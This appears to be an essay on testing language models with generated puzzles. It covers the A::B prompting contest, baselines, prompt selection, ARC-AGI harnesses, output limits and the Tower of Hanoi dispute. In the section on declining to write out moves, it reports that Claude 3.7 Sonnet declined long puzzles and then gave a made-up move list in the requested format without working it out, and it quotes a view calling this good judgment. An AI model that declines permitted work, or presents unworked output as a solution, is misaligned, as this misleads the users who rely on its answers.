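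The mismatch also shows up on single instances. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on items that more people got right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. In *CREATE* (2026), a test of picture-association puzzles, people attempted 80 puzzles. Of these, 26 were solved by at least one participant but by none of the eleven models, and nine were solved by at least one model but by no participant.

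The safest course is to choose a difficulty measure that fits how a model might solve the puzzle, then try it on a small batch of puzzles kept out of the final test. If the model's success rate doesn't fall as the measure rises, the tester has no grounds for calling the upper levels hard for that model.

### What a trivial strategy scores

A trivial strategy is a way of answering that ignores most or all of the task. A result must beat that strategy's success rate before it can count as evidence of ability. In the A::B contest, one entrant reported success on `#B #B #B #A #B #B #A #B #B B# B# B#`, and another replied that this row was already solved.

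A program that only copies the row it receives succeeds on (n + 1)/2ⁿ of random rows, but copying is not the best trivial strategy. Another program could move all left-facing tokens to the front, keep each group in order and delete nothing. It would be right whenever no tokens vanish, which means that no `A#` stands before a `#A` and no `B#` before a `#B`. If m of the n tokens are `A` tokens, then m + 1 of their direction patterns meet this condition, and so do n − m + 1 of the patterns for the `B` tokens. Adding up all the cases gives

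$$\frac{1}{4^n}\sum_{m=0}^{n}\binom{n}{m}(m+1)(n-m+1) = \frac{n+1+n(n-1)/4}{2^n}.$$

| Tokens in the row | Copy the row | Move left-facing tokens to the front, delete nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.75% | 34.4% |
| 7 | 6.25% | 14.5% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.01% |

A model that scores 15% on seven-token rows may therefore have learned to move tokens without learning that equal letters vanish. At twelve tokens, both strategies are too weak to explain a score near 90%. The check matters more for puzzles with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, where random guessing scores 50%.

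Trivial strategies, such as submitting an arbitrary word, can also expose a broken test. *Reasoning Core* describes in its audit a REASONING GYM task about whether a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid simulation with fixed rules, comes to a halt. The scoring program converts both the model's answer and the correct one into truth values, but it converts any text to "true". Every answer that isn't blank therefore gets full marks, even if it is wrong or nonsense.

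### Sampling across difficulty levels

Random generation often produces too few hard instances to say anything about them. Suppose that 70% of a generator's rows are easy, 25% medium and 5% hard, and that a model solves 95%, 60% and 10% of them, in that order. A test of 60 random rows would include only three hard ones on average. The tester can draw 20 rows from each level instead, but the plain average of the three rates is then 55%, which is not the success rate on random rows. To get that rate, the tester has to weight each level by how often it occurs:

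$$0.70 \times 95\% + 0.25 \times 60\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 82\%$$

The 82% is the relevant figure for a claim about random twelve-token rows. To test whether a model can handle every level, we need the three separate rates, and the 10% shows that it can't.

The rules of the A::B contest set a range of 0 to 24 rewrites per instance but didn't specify how often each number would come up. VictorTaelin offered a second prize for the cheapest working prompt, and a contestant quoted its rules as requiring 12 instances "of each difficulty level". Rows spread evenly from 0 to 24 rewrites need 12 rewrites on average, about twice as many as random rows.

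Sampling evenly across step counts also changes the score of a trivial strategy. With equal numbers of rows at each of the 25 step counts from 0 to 24, one row in 25 needs no rewriting, so copying the row succeeds on 4% of the test instead of 0.3%. The tester should calculate this score for the final set of instances as well as for the original generator.

A program can fill the levels by drawing random rows, counting the rewrites each one needs with the solver, and keeping a row if its level still has room. This stops working near the maximum, since a level for 36 rewrites would contain the same two rows over and over. It is better to group the highest counts into one band, such as 25 to 36 rewrites, and to report how many rewrites the rows in it needed.

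## Choosing the prompt, the tools and the output limit

After generating the puzzles, the tester has to choose a prompt, an output limit, and which tools, if any, the model can use. In the A::B contest, better prompts reportedly raised the success rate from about 10% to over 90% in two days.

### How a contestant won the A::B contest

VictorTaelin claimed that the limits of the transformer design made A::B intractable for GPTs, "no matter how much you scale them". *What can LLMs never do?*, a 2024 essay, quotes him blaming the rigidity of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each token to the ones before it. If he was right, no prompt should have helped much, because a prompt doesn't change the design.

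The contest tested this by allowing almost anything in the prompt, including examples, research papers, code and promises of money to the model. The model had to solve each row in a single call, without outside tools or extra training. The first prompt to solve 45 of 50 rows would win $10,000.

*Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, a newsletter item about the contest, reports that the best models solved only 10% at first and that entrants passed 90% within 48 hours. The item doesn't give the prompt or the number of rows behind the 10%, so that figure is only a rough baseline. *What can LLMs never do?* reports that someone won the prize even sooner, "within the day".

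A contestant using the name futuristfrog beat the challenge. VictorTaelin announced the win and published the winning prompt and the program that tested it. He doesn't name the winning model on the contest page, but a commenter on *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* wrote that the solution used Opus, presumably Claude 3 Opus.

He also offered 2,500 dollars for the cheapest prompt that could solve at least 10 of 12 rows. choltha won with Claude 3 Opus, spending 2.76 dollars on the twelve rows, and gave most of the credit for the prompt to another entrant, aniemerg. A third entrant, ismellpillows, reported 11 correct out of 12 with a version of GPT-4, for 1.85 dollars. The entrants ran these tests themselves, on only twelve rows, but the results suggest that success didn't depend on one unusual model or one lucky prompt.

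### What a prompt can add

VictorTaelin's original prompt doesn't tell the model how to search a row for the next facing pair, how to keep its place or how to check its work.

Contestants filled these gaps. The prompt choltha used gives each token a number that stays with it from step to step, and shows the model how to go through the row pair by pair and write down whether each pair changes. If the model drops a token while copying the row, the missing number makes the mistake easier to notice.

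A commenter on the contest page, mateon1, tried giving the model the procedure as a short Python program, which the model has to work through itself because nothing runs the code. The prompt contains an instruction to behave like a Linux terminal, the program, and a log of its output for one row. The model then has to produce the log for a new row. This didn't work with Mixtral, an openly available model, which often "rewrote" pairs that no rule covers, such as `A# A#`.

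Some prompts changed the notation. `A#` and `#A` contain the same two characters, and a model's tokenizer may split them into pieces that don't match the puzzle's tokens. In *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, cschubiner replaced the hash on left-facing tokens with a percent sign, so that `#A` became `%A` and a facing pair always contained two different signs. The prediction-market commenter who renamed the tokens to A, B, C and D reported that GPT-4 then made only one mistake, in its second step. The commenter also added instructions and reported only one row, so we can't tell what the new names contributed.

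Adding instructions to a prompt doesn't always help. The prompt by cschubiner asks the model to propose two possible rewrites at every step, score each out of ten for how much it would shorten the row, and pick one. In A::B, the order of the rewrites affects neither the final row nor the number of steps, so comparing them adds text and chances for error without any benefit. The prompt's example row also has a typo, so it doesn't match the worked solution below it. The prompt comes with no results, so a tester who wanted to use it would have to try it with and without the scoring step.

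### Whether a long prompt reveals an ability or provides one

A critic of the contest could say that the contestants solved A::B and the model only followed their instructions. VictorTaelin made a similar objection to connecting a GPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics. He argued that Wolfram Alpha is a collection of solutions designed by humans, so it doesn't enable the model to solve new problems. A detailed procedure in a prompt is also a solution designed by humans. *What can LLMs never do?* argues more generally that the more of our own intelligence we build into a system, the more likely its output is to look right.

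But the model still has to carry out the procedure. Contestants weren't allowed to train the model, so the same Opus network that failed with the plain prompt succeeded with the long one. The prompt also wasn't enough without a capable model. The entrant choltha tried the same approach with Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, but Sonnet made too many mistakes to reach 10 out of 12.

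Both arguments are right, but about different claims. The win is good evidence that a GPT could apply given rules accurately over a fairly long series of steps, at least if the winning prompt made it write those steps out. This refutes the claim that the transformer design makes twelve-token rows intractable. But the win is almost no evidence that a GPT could read unfamiliar rules and devise a reliable method by itself, because the contestants did that for it.

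It helps to imagine giving a new prompt to a person with a pen and paper. Most of us would say the person has learned A::B if they can solve new rows using the rules, some examples and a way to keep their place, but if the prompt contains a table of answers, we would say only that they can look things up. The comparison also helps identify help that a person wouldn't need. For example, people easily tell `A#` from `#A`, so a prompt that changes the notation removes an obstacle that has little to do with rewriting.

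A second check is to try the same prompt on larger instances. A general procedure still applies to a row of thirteen tokens, but a table of twelve-token answers is useless there. Training can produce the same kind of narrow success. *What can LLMs never do?* describes a GPT model that learned to predict some cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to fixed rules. The model had trained on rows of 32 cells and failed on rows of 64 or 96. A prompt full of twelve-token examples could have a similar effect, and testing the winning prompts at sixteen and twenty tokens would have shown whether it did. Success at the larger size is more informative than failure, because a failure may only mean that a longer answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

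### The ordinary prompt, the average prompt and the best prompt

Write R(q) for the model's success rate with prompt q, with everything else held fixed. A tester can report R for one ordinary prompt q₀, the average over a set of reasonable prompts, or the highest rate among the prompts tried:

$$R(q_0), \qquad \sum_q w(q)\,R(q), \qquad \max_q R(q)$$

The weights w(q) add up to 1 and reflect how much each prompt should count. If five prompts have success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%, and the first is the ordinary prompt, then the ordinary rate is 10%, the average with equal weights is 40%, and the best rate is 90%.

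| Figure | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with one ordinary prompt | The model solves this share of instances when someone asks in this way | Whether another wording would work much better or worse |
| Average over reasonable prompts | The model solves this share when people ask in their various ways | Which wordings fail |
| Rate with the best prompt found | The model can reach this rate with suitable help | How often users would get such a result, and whether a better prompt exists |

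The prediction market about GPT-5 tests an ordinary prompt, because it requires the wording of the original post. The contest tested the best prompt people could find, which was the right choice for a claim that GPTs would never solve the puzzle. A low success rate with the best prompt would have been weaker evidence than a high one, because it depends on how hard people have looked for a better prompt. If two people had tried for an afternoon and reached 40%, their result would have shown little about the limits of the design.

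Nobody in the contest measured the average. A tester could do so by asking twenty people who don't know how the model performs to explain A::B in their own words, testing the model on the same rows with each explanation, and giving each result a weight of 1/20. The average would describe how the model responds to those people, or to others who write like them. Reporting the lowest rate is also useful, because a model that solves 90% of rows with nineteen of the prompts and none with the twentieth still averages 85.5%, which hides its complete failure with that one prompt.

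The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between models. A prompt that somebody spent a week adjusting for Opus gives Opus an advantage over Sonnet or GPT-4. A fair comparison requires either an ordinary prompt for all of them or the same effort to find a good prompt for each.

### Choosing a prompt on one batch and measuring it on another

When a tester tries several prompts, the highest score usually overstates that prompt's true success rate, because it partly reflects luck. Suppose a tester tries twenty prompts on 50 rows, all of them have a true success rate of 60%, and each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. The scores will still vary by chance, and the best one will be about 73% on average. If the tester runs that prompt on 50 new rows, it will solve 60% of them on average, because the extra 13 points came from picking the prompt after seeing the results.

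The remedy is to develop prompts on one batch of instances, choose one, and measure it once on a new batch. This costs little with a generator, because the tester pays only for the model's answers. If the result is disappointing and the tester revises the prompt, the next measurement needs another new batch.

The final rules of the A::B contest enforced this order well by requiring entrants to post a hash of their prompt before the deadline. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. Everyone could therefore check later that an entrant hadn't altered the prompt, while competitors couldn't copy it in the meantime. VictorTaelin planned to make the testing program public only after the deadline. But entrants could submit as many prompts as they liked, and each one was another chance to pass by luck.

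The same problem arises with the software built around a model. In 2024, ARC Prize listed scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, for public tasks and for tasks it kept mostly private. The entry by MARA and MIT scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the others. Its developers may have fitted their system to the public tasks, but the other tasks may also have been harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without such software, also scored lower on the other tasks, at 14% compared with 21% on the public ones. Ryan Greenblatt's system scored about the same on both, with 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the others.

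### Whether newer models depend less on the prompt

To measure prompt sensitivity properly, researchers would run many wordings on the same instances, with one older and one newer model, and compare how much each model's rate varies. The A::B results show a difference of about 80 points between early attempts and the best prompts in 2024, but contestants changed the models, the notation, the examples and the procedure all at once, so the effect of wording can't be isolated.

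Newer models may need less coaching. In *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, a 2026 post about a public attempt to get Claude to do some Ancient Greek homework correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first try and "nothing else worked". The better model may have removed the need for a clever prompt. A commenter checked whether Opus 4.7's tokenizer splits accented Greek letters more cleanly than its predecessor's, and found that this probably didn't explain the difference. However, this evidence comes from one piece of homework and compares models rather than prompts.

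Even a careful study could give a misleading answer if its puzzles were too easy. A model that solves 98% of rows with an ordinary prompt can gain at most two percentage points from a better one, so its sensitivity to the prompt will look small. The tester should compare models at sizes where each of them still fails fairly often. That might mean seven-token rows for an old model and rows of forty or more tokens for a new one.

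Models have not clearly become less dependent on the software around them, called the harness. Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an evolutionary search that scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI in 2024. The software repeatedly had the model revise and combine earlier attempts. The same model scored 14% on the same tasks with a single attempt each. The contest allowed up to $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 a task, so part of the gain of nearly 40 points came from using far more computation. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by about 37 points between two harnesses. The tests and scoring methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but the newer model still depended heavily on its harness.

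### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

On the same day, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model as of autumn 2026, so the difference does not reflect progress over time. Most of it comes from what the software keeps from one turn of a game to the next.

Memory matters on this test because the games take many turns. A player that forgets what it tried ten moves ago will waste moves trying it again, which lowers its score. In an interview in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize contrasted its planned games with "stateless" tests, in which a model gives a single answer to a question. A stateless test can't show whether a player can explore an unfamiliar place or make a plan and follow it.

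The standard harness, with its notes, isn't tied to any one company's model, so its 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with other models under the same conditions. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, relies on memory features that OpenAI designed. Its 99.9% measures the model and those features together, which is closer to what a customer with access to both would get. Comparing the 99.9% with another model's score on the standard harness would confuse a difference in software with a difference between models.

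People who play the games remember their earlier thoughts without special help, so the adapter seems to remove a handicap rather than give the model answers. The higher score is reasonable evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games and play them efficiently, as long as the claim specifies the harness. The 62.7% figure is the relevant one for the claim that Astra can do so with any software that lets it take notes.

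People designed the games by hand, so neither score is a success rate on generated instances. ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring private. They are new to the model, as fresh A::B rows are, but a tester has no program that could generate a thousand more. There is also no generator to determine how far the score applies to other games, so that depends on how much those games resemble the ones tested.

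### Written answers and programs

A program of about twenty lines can solve A::B by applying the four rules until no facing pair remains. If it has no bugs, it works on rows of any length that fit in memory. VictorTaelin therefore banned code execution, but a ban only works if somebody checks for violations. One entrant had seen a prompt work in ChatGPT, but it failed when choltha tested it. A screenshot then suggested that ChatGPT had used its code interpreter, a tool that runs programs. The entrant hadn't known that this was against the rules. A tester should switch such tools off where possible and check the logs for calls to them.

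Whether to let a model use code depends on the claim being tested. An employer who needs correct answers may not care how the model finds them. But if the claim is that a model can follow rules over many steps, a program would carry out the steps that the test is supposed to measure.

*PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles in two ways. In the first test, the models gave their moves in words. In the second, each model wrote 32 programs per puzzle, and the researchers ran them to play it. The table gives results for four models on single-player puzzles without chance elements, at the harder of two difficulty levels. Scores run from 0 to 1.

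| Model | Moves in words | Average program | Best of 32 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Nine of the eleven models in the study did better answering in words than with their average program, but eight of the eleven did better with their best program than in words. The uncertainty is very large. Long and colleagues give Gemini's 0.44 a margin of plus or minus 1.02, wider than the whole scale, so the table is weak evidence about any single model. The best programs also have the selection problem described above, because the protocol doesn't retest them on new instances.

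On two-player games the pattern often reversed. At the harder level, GPT-4.1 scored 0.45 when it answered in words, while the average program it wrote scored 0.72. But the programs played against other programs, so the opponents changed too. The researchers' hand-written strategies rose from 0.60 to 0.75 between the same two settings, so some of GPT-4.1's gain may come from weaker opponents.

Programs also change what counts as a repeated test. Suppose a model writes 32 programs for A::B, of which 24 are correct and 8 have a bug that spoils every row. The average success rate is 75%, whether the tester runs them on ten rows or ten thousand. To estimate the model's ability to write these programs more precisely, the tester needs more programs, not more rows. But a user might need only one correct program. If the user can try the programs on a few solved rows and discard the ones that fail,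 the model is far more useful than the 75% success rate implies.

### How much room to allow for an answer

A tester can estimate in advance how long a written solution will be. If a model writes out the whole row at the start and after each rewrite, and each A::B token takes w word pieces, a row of n tokens that needs s rewrites takes at most about

$$w \times n \times (s+1)$$

word pieces. Assume that w is 3. The longest solution for twelve tokens, with 36 rewrites, then takes 3 × 12 × 37 = 1,332 word pieces, and the longest for twenty tokens takes 6,060. The contest's limit of 32,000 covers every row of up to 34 tokens, but at 35 the longest solution no longer fits.

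These figures allow nothing for explanations or checks, which can take up most of an answer. On the contest page, an entrant who tested IronChariot's prompt with a limit of 4,096 tokens got 8 correct answers out of 12, and three of the four failures reached the limit before finishing. With the prompt that choltha used, the model needed only about 1,270 tokens per row on average. A test of these two prompts with a 4,096-token limit therefore partly measures how briefly each one makes the model write.

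Many newer models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and this often counts towards the limit. It is safest to run a small trial batch at the largest puzzle size in the claim, look at the longest answers, and set the limit well above them. If the model can't produce answers that long, the claim has to state the limit. The claim also has to state any settings that control how much the model reasons, such as the effort setting that made such a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

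## Scoring answers and reading the fall in success as puzzles grow

A program that scores answers only as right or wrong loses information, because a model can also run out of room, decline the task or give the right answer in the wrong form. These failures tend to become more common as puzzles grow, which is also when testers most want to know what a falling success rate means. The best-known dispute about such a fall concerns the Tower of Hanoi and is largely about what the failed answers contained.

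### Six possible outcomes

| Outcome | What happens on an A::B row |
|---|---|
| Correct | The model gives the right final row |
| Wrong | The model finishes with some other row |
| Cut off | The model reaches the output limit before giving a final row |
| Declined | The model explains that the task is too long and stops, or offers a method instead |
| Badly formatted | The right row is there, but not in the form the prompt asked for |
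| Solved against the rules | The right row comes from a forbidden tool, such as a code interpreter |

Most tests count only correct answers as successes, but the other outcomes support different conclusions. A wrong answer shows that the model made a mistake somewhere, while a cut-off answer may contain no mistakes before it stops. A model that declines to answer may or may not be able to solve the puzzle. A correct answer obtained with a forbidden tool doesn't show whether the model could have solved the puzzle without it.

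Badly formatted answers are the hardest to score by rule. The A::B contest required the final row to appear between two solution tags. On the contest page, choltha describes one answer from Gemini 1.5 Pro as "Weird formatting, but correct solution". A tester who wants to measure rewriting ability should accept an answer like that, as long as the scoring program applies the same standard to every model. But a program that accepts any answer containing the right row is too lenient, because it will pass a model that writes down five candidate rows and never chooses one.

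Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, suggest that a model that makes a formatting error may also have made a reasoning error. Their system throws such answers away and asks again, which makes sense when the aim is to get right answers. In a test, throwing them away removes failures from the count and raises the success rate.

### Eight right, one wrong, three cut off

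The scoring rule can matter a lot, as the test of IronChariot's A::B prompt shows. The prompt got 8 rows right and one wrong, and three answers were cut off. VictorTaelin had announced that an answer without a solution would count as a miss, so the success rate was 8/12, or 67%, below the 10/12 (83%) needed for the second prize. Excluding the three cut-off answers would raise the rate to 8/9, or 89%, which would have been enough.

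The 89% is how often the model was right when it finished. This figure favours the model because the answers that get cut off tend to be the long ones. The wrong answer was to instance 5, which needed 10 rewrites, and the cut-off answers were to instances 8, 10 and 11. If the list climbs by two rewrites per instance, as instance 5 suggests, those three needed 16, 20 and 22 rewrites. Dropping them would then remove three of the four hardest instances.

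With enough room, the model would have scored between 8/12 and 11/12, or 67% to 92%. The best remedy is to run the three rows again with a higher limit. If the model doesn't allow one, the tester can publish the count for each outcome, so readers can apply whichever rule suits their claim.

In larger tests, both rules can give very inaccurate success rates. Suppose 60 of 100 rows are short and the model solves 57 of them. Of the 40 long rows, 30 hit the limit, and the model solves 5 of the other 10. Counting the cut-off answers as misses gives 62%, and dropping them gives 62/70, or 89%. If the model would solve half of all the long rows without the limit, its success rate would be 77%.

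### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

Shojaee and colleagues asked models to list the moves that take a stack of n disks from the first peg to the third. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 4,095 for twelve.

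The experiment tested five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. It also tested two models that don't write out their working first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The simulator accepted solutions longer than the minimum but failed any answer that contained an illegal move.

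With thinking turned on, Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven and eight disks, and their success rates were close to zero beyond a certain size, which differed between models. The amount of reasoning rose with the number of disks, then fell as the models approached the size at which they stopped succeeding, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

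The researchers then put the recursive procedure into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one, but the models failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before.

They got the same result with Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers on a line of 2n + 1 squares have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The result is less surprising there because the procedure in the prompt is a search. The model tries every forward move and backs up when it gets stuck, so it still has to find the solution itself.

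The scoring also kept only answers in the requested format. If the removed answers were mostly failures, the published rates are too high, so readers need to know how many were removed. The number of scored answers seems to have varied. DeepSeek-R1's success rate at eight disks was 18.2%, which can't come from exactly 25 answers, because each would be worth four percentage points. Four successes out of 22 would give that rate, as would six out of 33.

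### A limit on reasoning, or on reliability

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain level of complexity. They saw the decrease in the amount of reasoning as a sign of a fundamental limit. They took the test in which models were given the procedure as evidence that models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

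Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, calls the paper "pretty devastating". He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it, and he sees the Tower of Hanoi results as another example. He notes that Claude scored below 80% with seven disks and hardly ever succeeded with eight, though a computer science student can write a program that solves the puzzle. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, stressed in a message to him that the model was given the procedure and only had to follow the steps, but that having them did not help.

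Marcus admits that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, which weakens the argument. He answers that people invented computers for exactly such work, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. This answer changes the claim to one about reliability. The experiment is good evidence that a model that can't list 255 moves without a mistake is unreliable at long mechanical work. But it doesn't show that the model can't reason, because many people would fail the same test.

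Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, cares more about whether the models are useful and points out that they become more capable with tools. He also describes the puzzles as growing until the models "run out of output tokens". That was a common explanation of the failures at the time, but it doesn't fit the sizes at which the models first failed.

### Whether the models had enough room

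The best-known statement of this explanation is the comment by Opus and Lawsen. In its first version, they claimed that the Tower of Hanoi experiments exceeded the models' output limits. They assumed that a model writes out the complete list of moves again at each step of its reasoning, so the output length grows with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens are enough for only about six disks.

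Readers pointed out that models don't work like this on large puzzles, and instead go straight to the final list. In the second version, Lawsen, now the sole author, writes only that the experiments "risk exceeding" the limits. He estimates ten tokens per move. At that rate, the list for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, about 4% of the limit. The list for twelve disks still fits, at 40,950 tokens, but the list for thirteen needs 81,910 and does not.

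The output limit can therefore explain failures from thirteen disks upwards, but not at eight. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they ended their answers before they had to. Shojaee and colleagues also reply that the mistakes come early in the list of moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Shojaee and colleagues were right, though, to remove the sizes above twelve disks from the later version of their paper.

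Lawsen later distanced himself from the comment. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes him as saying he intended "obvious satire". The Decoder, a news site, reports that he never meant it as a genuine rebuttal, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses it as an error-ridden joke. This is a good reason not to cite the comment as an authority, but each of its arguments still needs checking. The comment was right about the impossible River Crossing puzzles and wrong about the output limit at the puzzle sizes that matter.

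The comment also reports a small test in which models wrote a program to solve the puzzle with fifteen disks instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The recursive program is in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. The test suggests that the models didn't fail for lack of a method, but it isn't evidence that they could carry out the method step by step.

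### Declining to write out the moves

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, reran the Tower of Hanoi experiment and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task took too many tokens to do by hand and give the correct algorithm. It then wrote an incorrect list of moves in the requested format without working them out. A program that checks only the list marks the answer wrong, although "declined" describes it better.

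This would also explain why the reasoning got shorter, since a model that skips working through a thousand moves writes less than one that works through a hundred. The Decoder quotes Chan as calling this "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models".

Chan's explanation is convincing for Claude at nine disks and above, where he observed the behaviour, but it doesn't account for the failures at seven and eight disks. It is also harder to check for o3-mini, whose reasoning shrank most, because OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning. Declining also isn't evidence that a model could have done the work, since a model that stops because it predicts it will make mistakes may be correct.

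### Asking for a few moves at a time

Another way to test the output-limit explanation is to ask for shorter answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using three to ten disks and ten trials at each size. They gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, then started the next request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

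They also tried two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory. This setup did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth between positions without finishing.

The result is strong evidence that the output limit didn't cause the failures at eight disks. It also weakens the idea that Gemini declined to write a long list, since nobody asked it for one. But splitting the work into short requests doesn't reduce the number of moves the model has to get right, and an early mistake can still make the trial fail, however short each answer is. The result therefore doesn't support the researchers' further conclusion that the difficulty must lie in the structure of the puzzle.

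### How small errors add up

Let a be the model's per-step accuracy, the probability that it gets one step right. Suppose that a is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that the model can't repair a mistake once it has made one. It gets the first step right with probability a, the first two with probability a × a, and all m steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = a^m.$$

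The table gives this probability for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | a = 0.99 | a = 0.999 | a = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves, on average, would solve five disks 97% of the time and ten disks only 36% of the time, even though it used the same method with the same accuracy per move. A sharp fall in the success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped using the method.

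The fall looks especially sharp because testers usually plot success against the number of disks. One more disk takes the number of moves from m to 2m + 1, so the success rate S changes according to

$$S(n+1) = a^{2m+1} = a \times S(n)^2.$$

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. A rate of 80% becomes 64% with one more disk, 41% with two and 17% with three. The same results would form a gradual curve if plotted against the number of moves.

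### Evidence that accuracy per step changes

The formula fits some of the results. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 99.3%. At the same accuracy, it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts on average. Its measured success rate at nine disks was near zero, so constant per-step accuracy is enough to explain this drop.

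Claude's results fit the formula less well. If its success rate at seven disks was close to the 80% that Marcus mentions, the formula predicts about 64% at eight, but Claude hardly ever succeeded there. The position of its first mistake also fits poorly. If half of the eight-disk attempts had gone wrong by move 50, per-step accuracy would be about 98.6%, and Claude would solve only 17% of the seven-disk puzzles.

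The first mistake sometimes came earlier in larger puzzles than in smaller ones. With ten disks, Claude got through more than 100 moves, but with twelve it made its first mistake before move 50. If accuracy per move were constant, the number of disks would not affect the chance of reaching move 50 without a mistake. Some of the difference may be luck, because the first mistake comes at very different points in different attempts. But Claude may well have been less accurate per move on the larger puzzle. Chan's observation is a possible reason, since a model that writes down moves without working them out will make more mistakes.

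A small error rate also can't explain failures on short puzzles. Checkers Jumping with four checkers of each colour takes (4 + 1)² − 1 = 24 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the models were already failing at this size. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would succeed 98% of the time. For its success rate to fall to 5%, its accuracy per step would have to be about 88%, or roughly one mistake in every eight moves. A model that makes so many mistakes has probably not found a working method, so here the researchers' explanation is stronger than the one based on occasional slips.

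Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling causes the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. The model failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with sampling. They reasonably conclude that sampling isn't the main cause, but the failures could still come from small errors building up, because the most probable next token can also be wrong. The test is also weak because repeated attempts at the same puzzle should produce nearly identical answers without random sampling, so the result at each size is close to that of a single attempt.

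### Longer tasks with a given plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that leaves out planning. Models were given a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to decide what to do next, so its failures were errors in executing a known plan.

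They summarize the results by the horizon, the number of steps at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s. Solving aᴴ = s for the number of steps H gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln a}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,930. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test with one-step questions, but it makes the task that the model can complete half the time ten times as long.

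In practice, per-step accuracy wasn't constant. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest of the tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect at the first step. Yet the success rate of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be as low as about 95.5% per turn to bring the success rate down to 50% after 15 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the conversation. Larger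 models were no less prone to it, but reasoning models were not affected. Since the models that failed at eight disks included reasoning models, self-conditioning is probably not the main reason for their failures.

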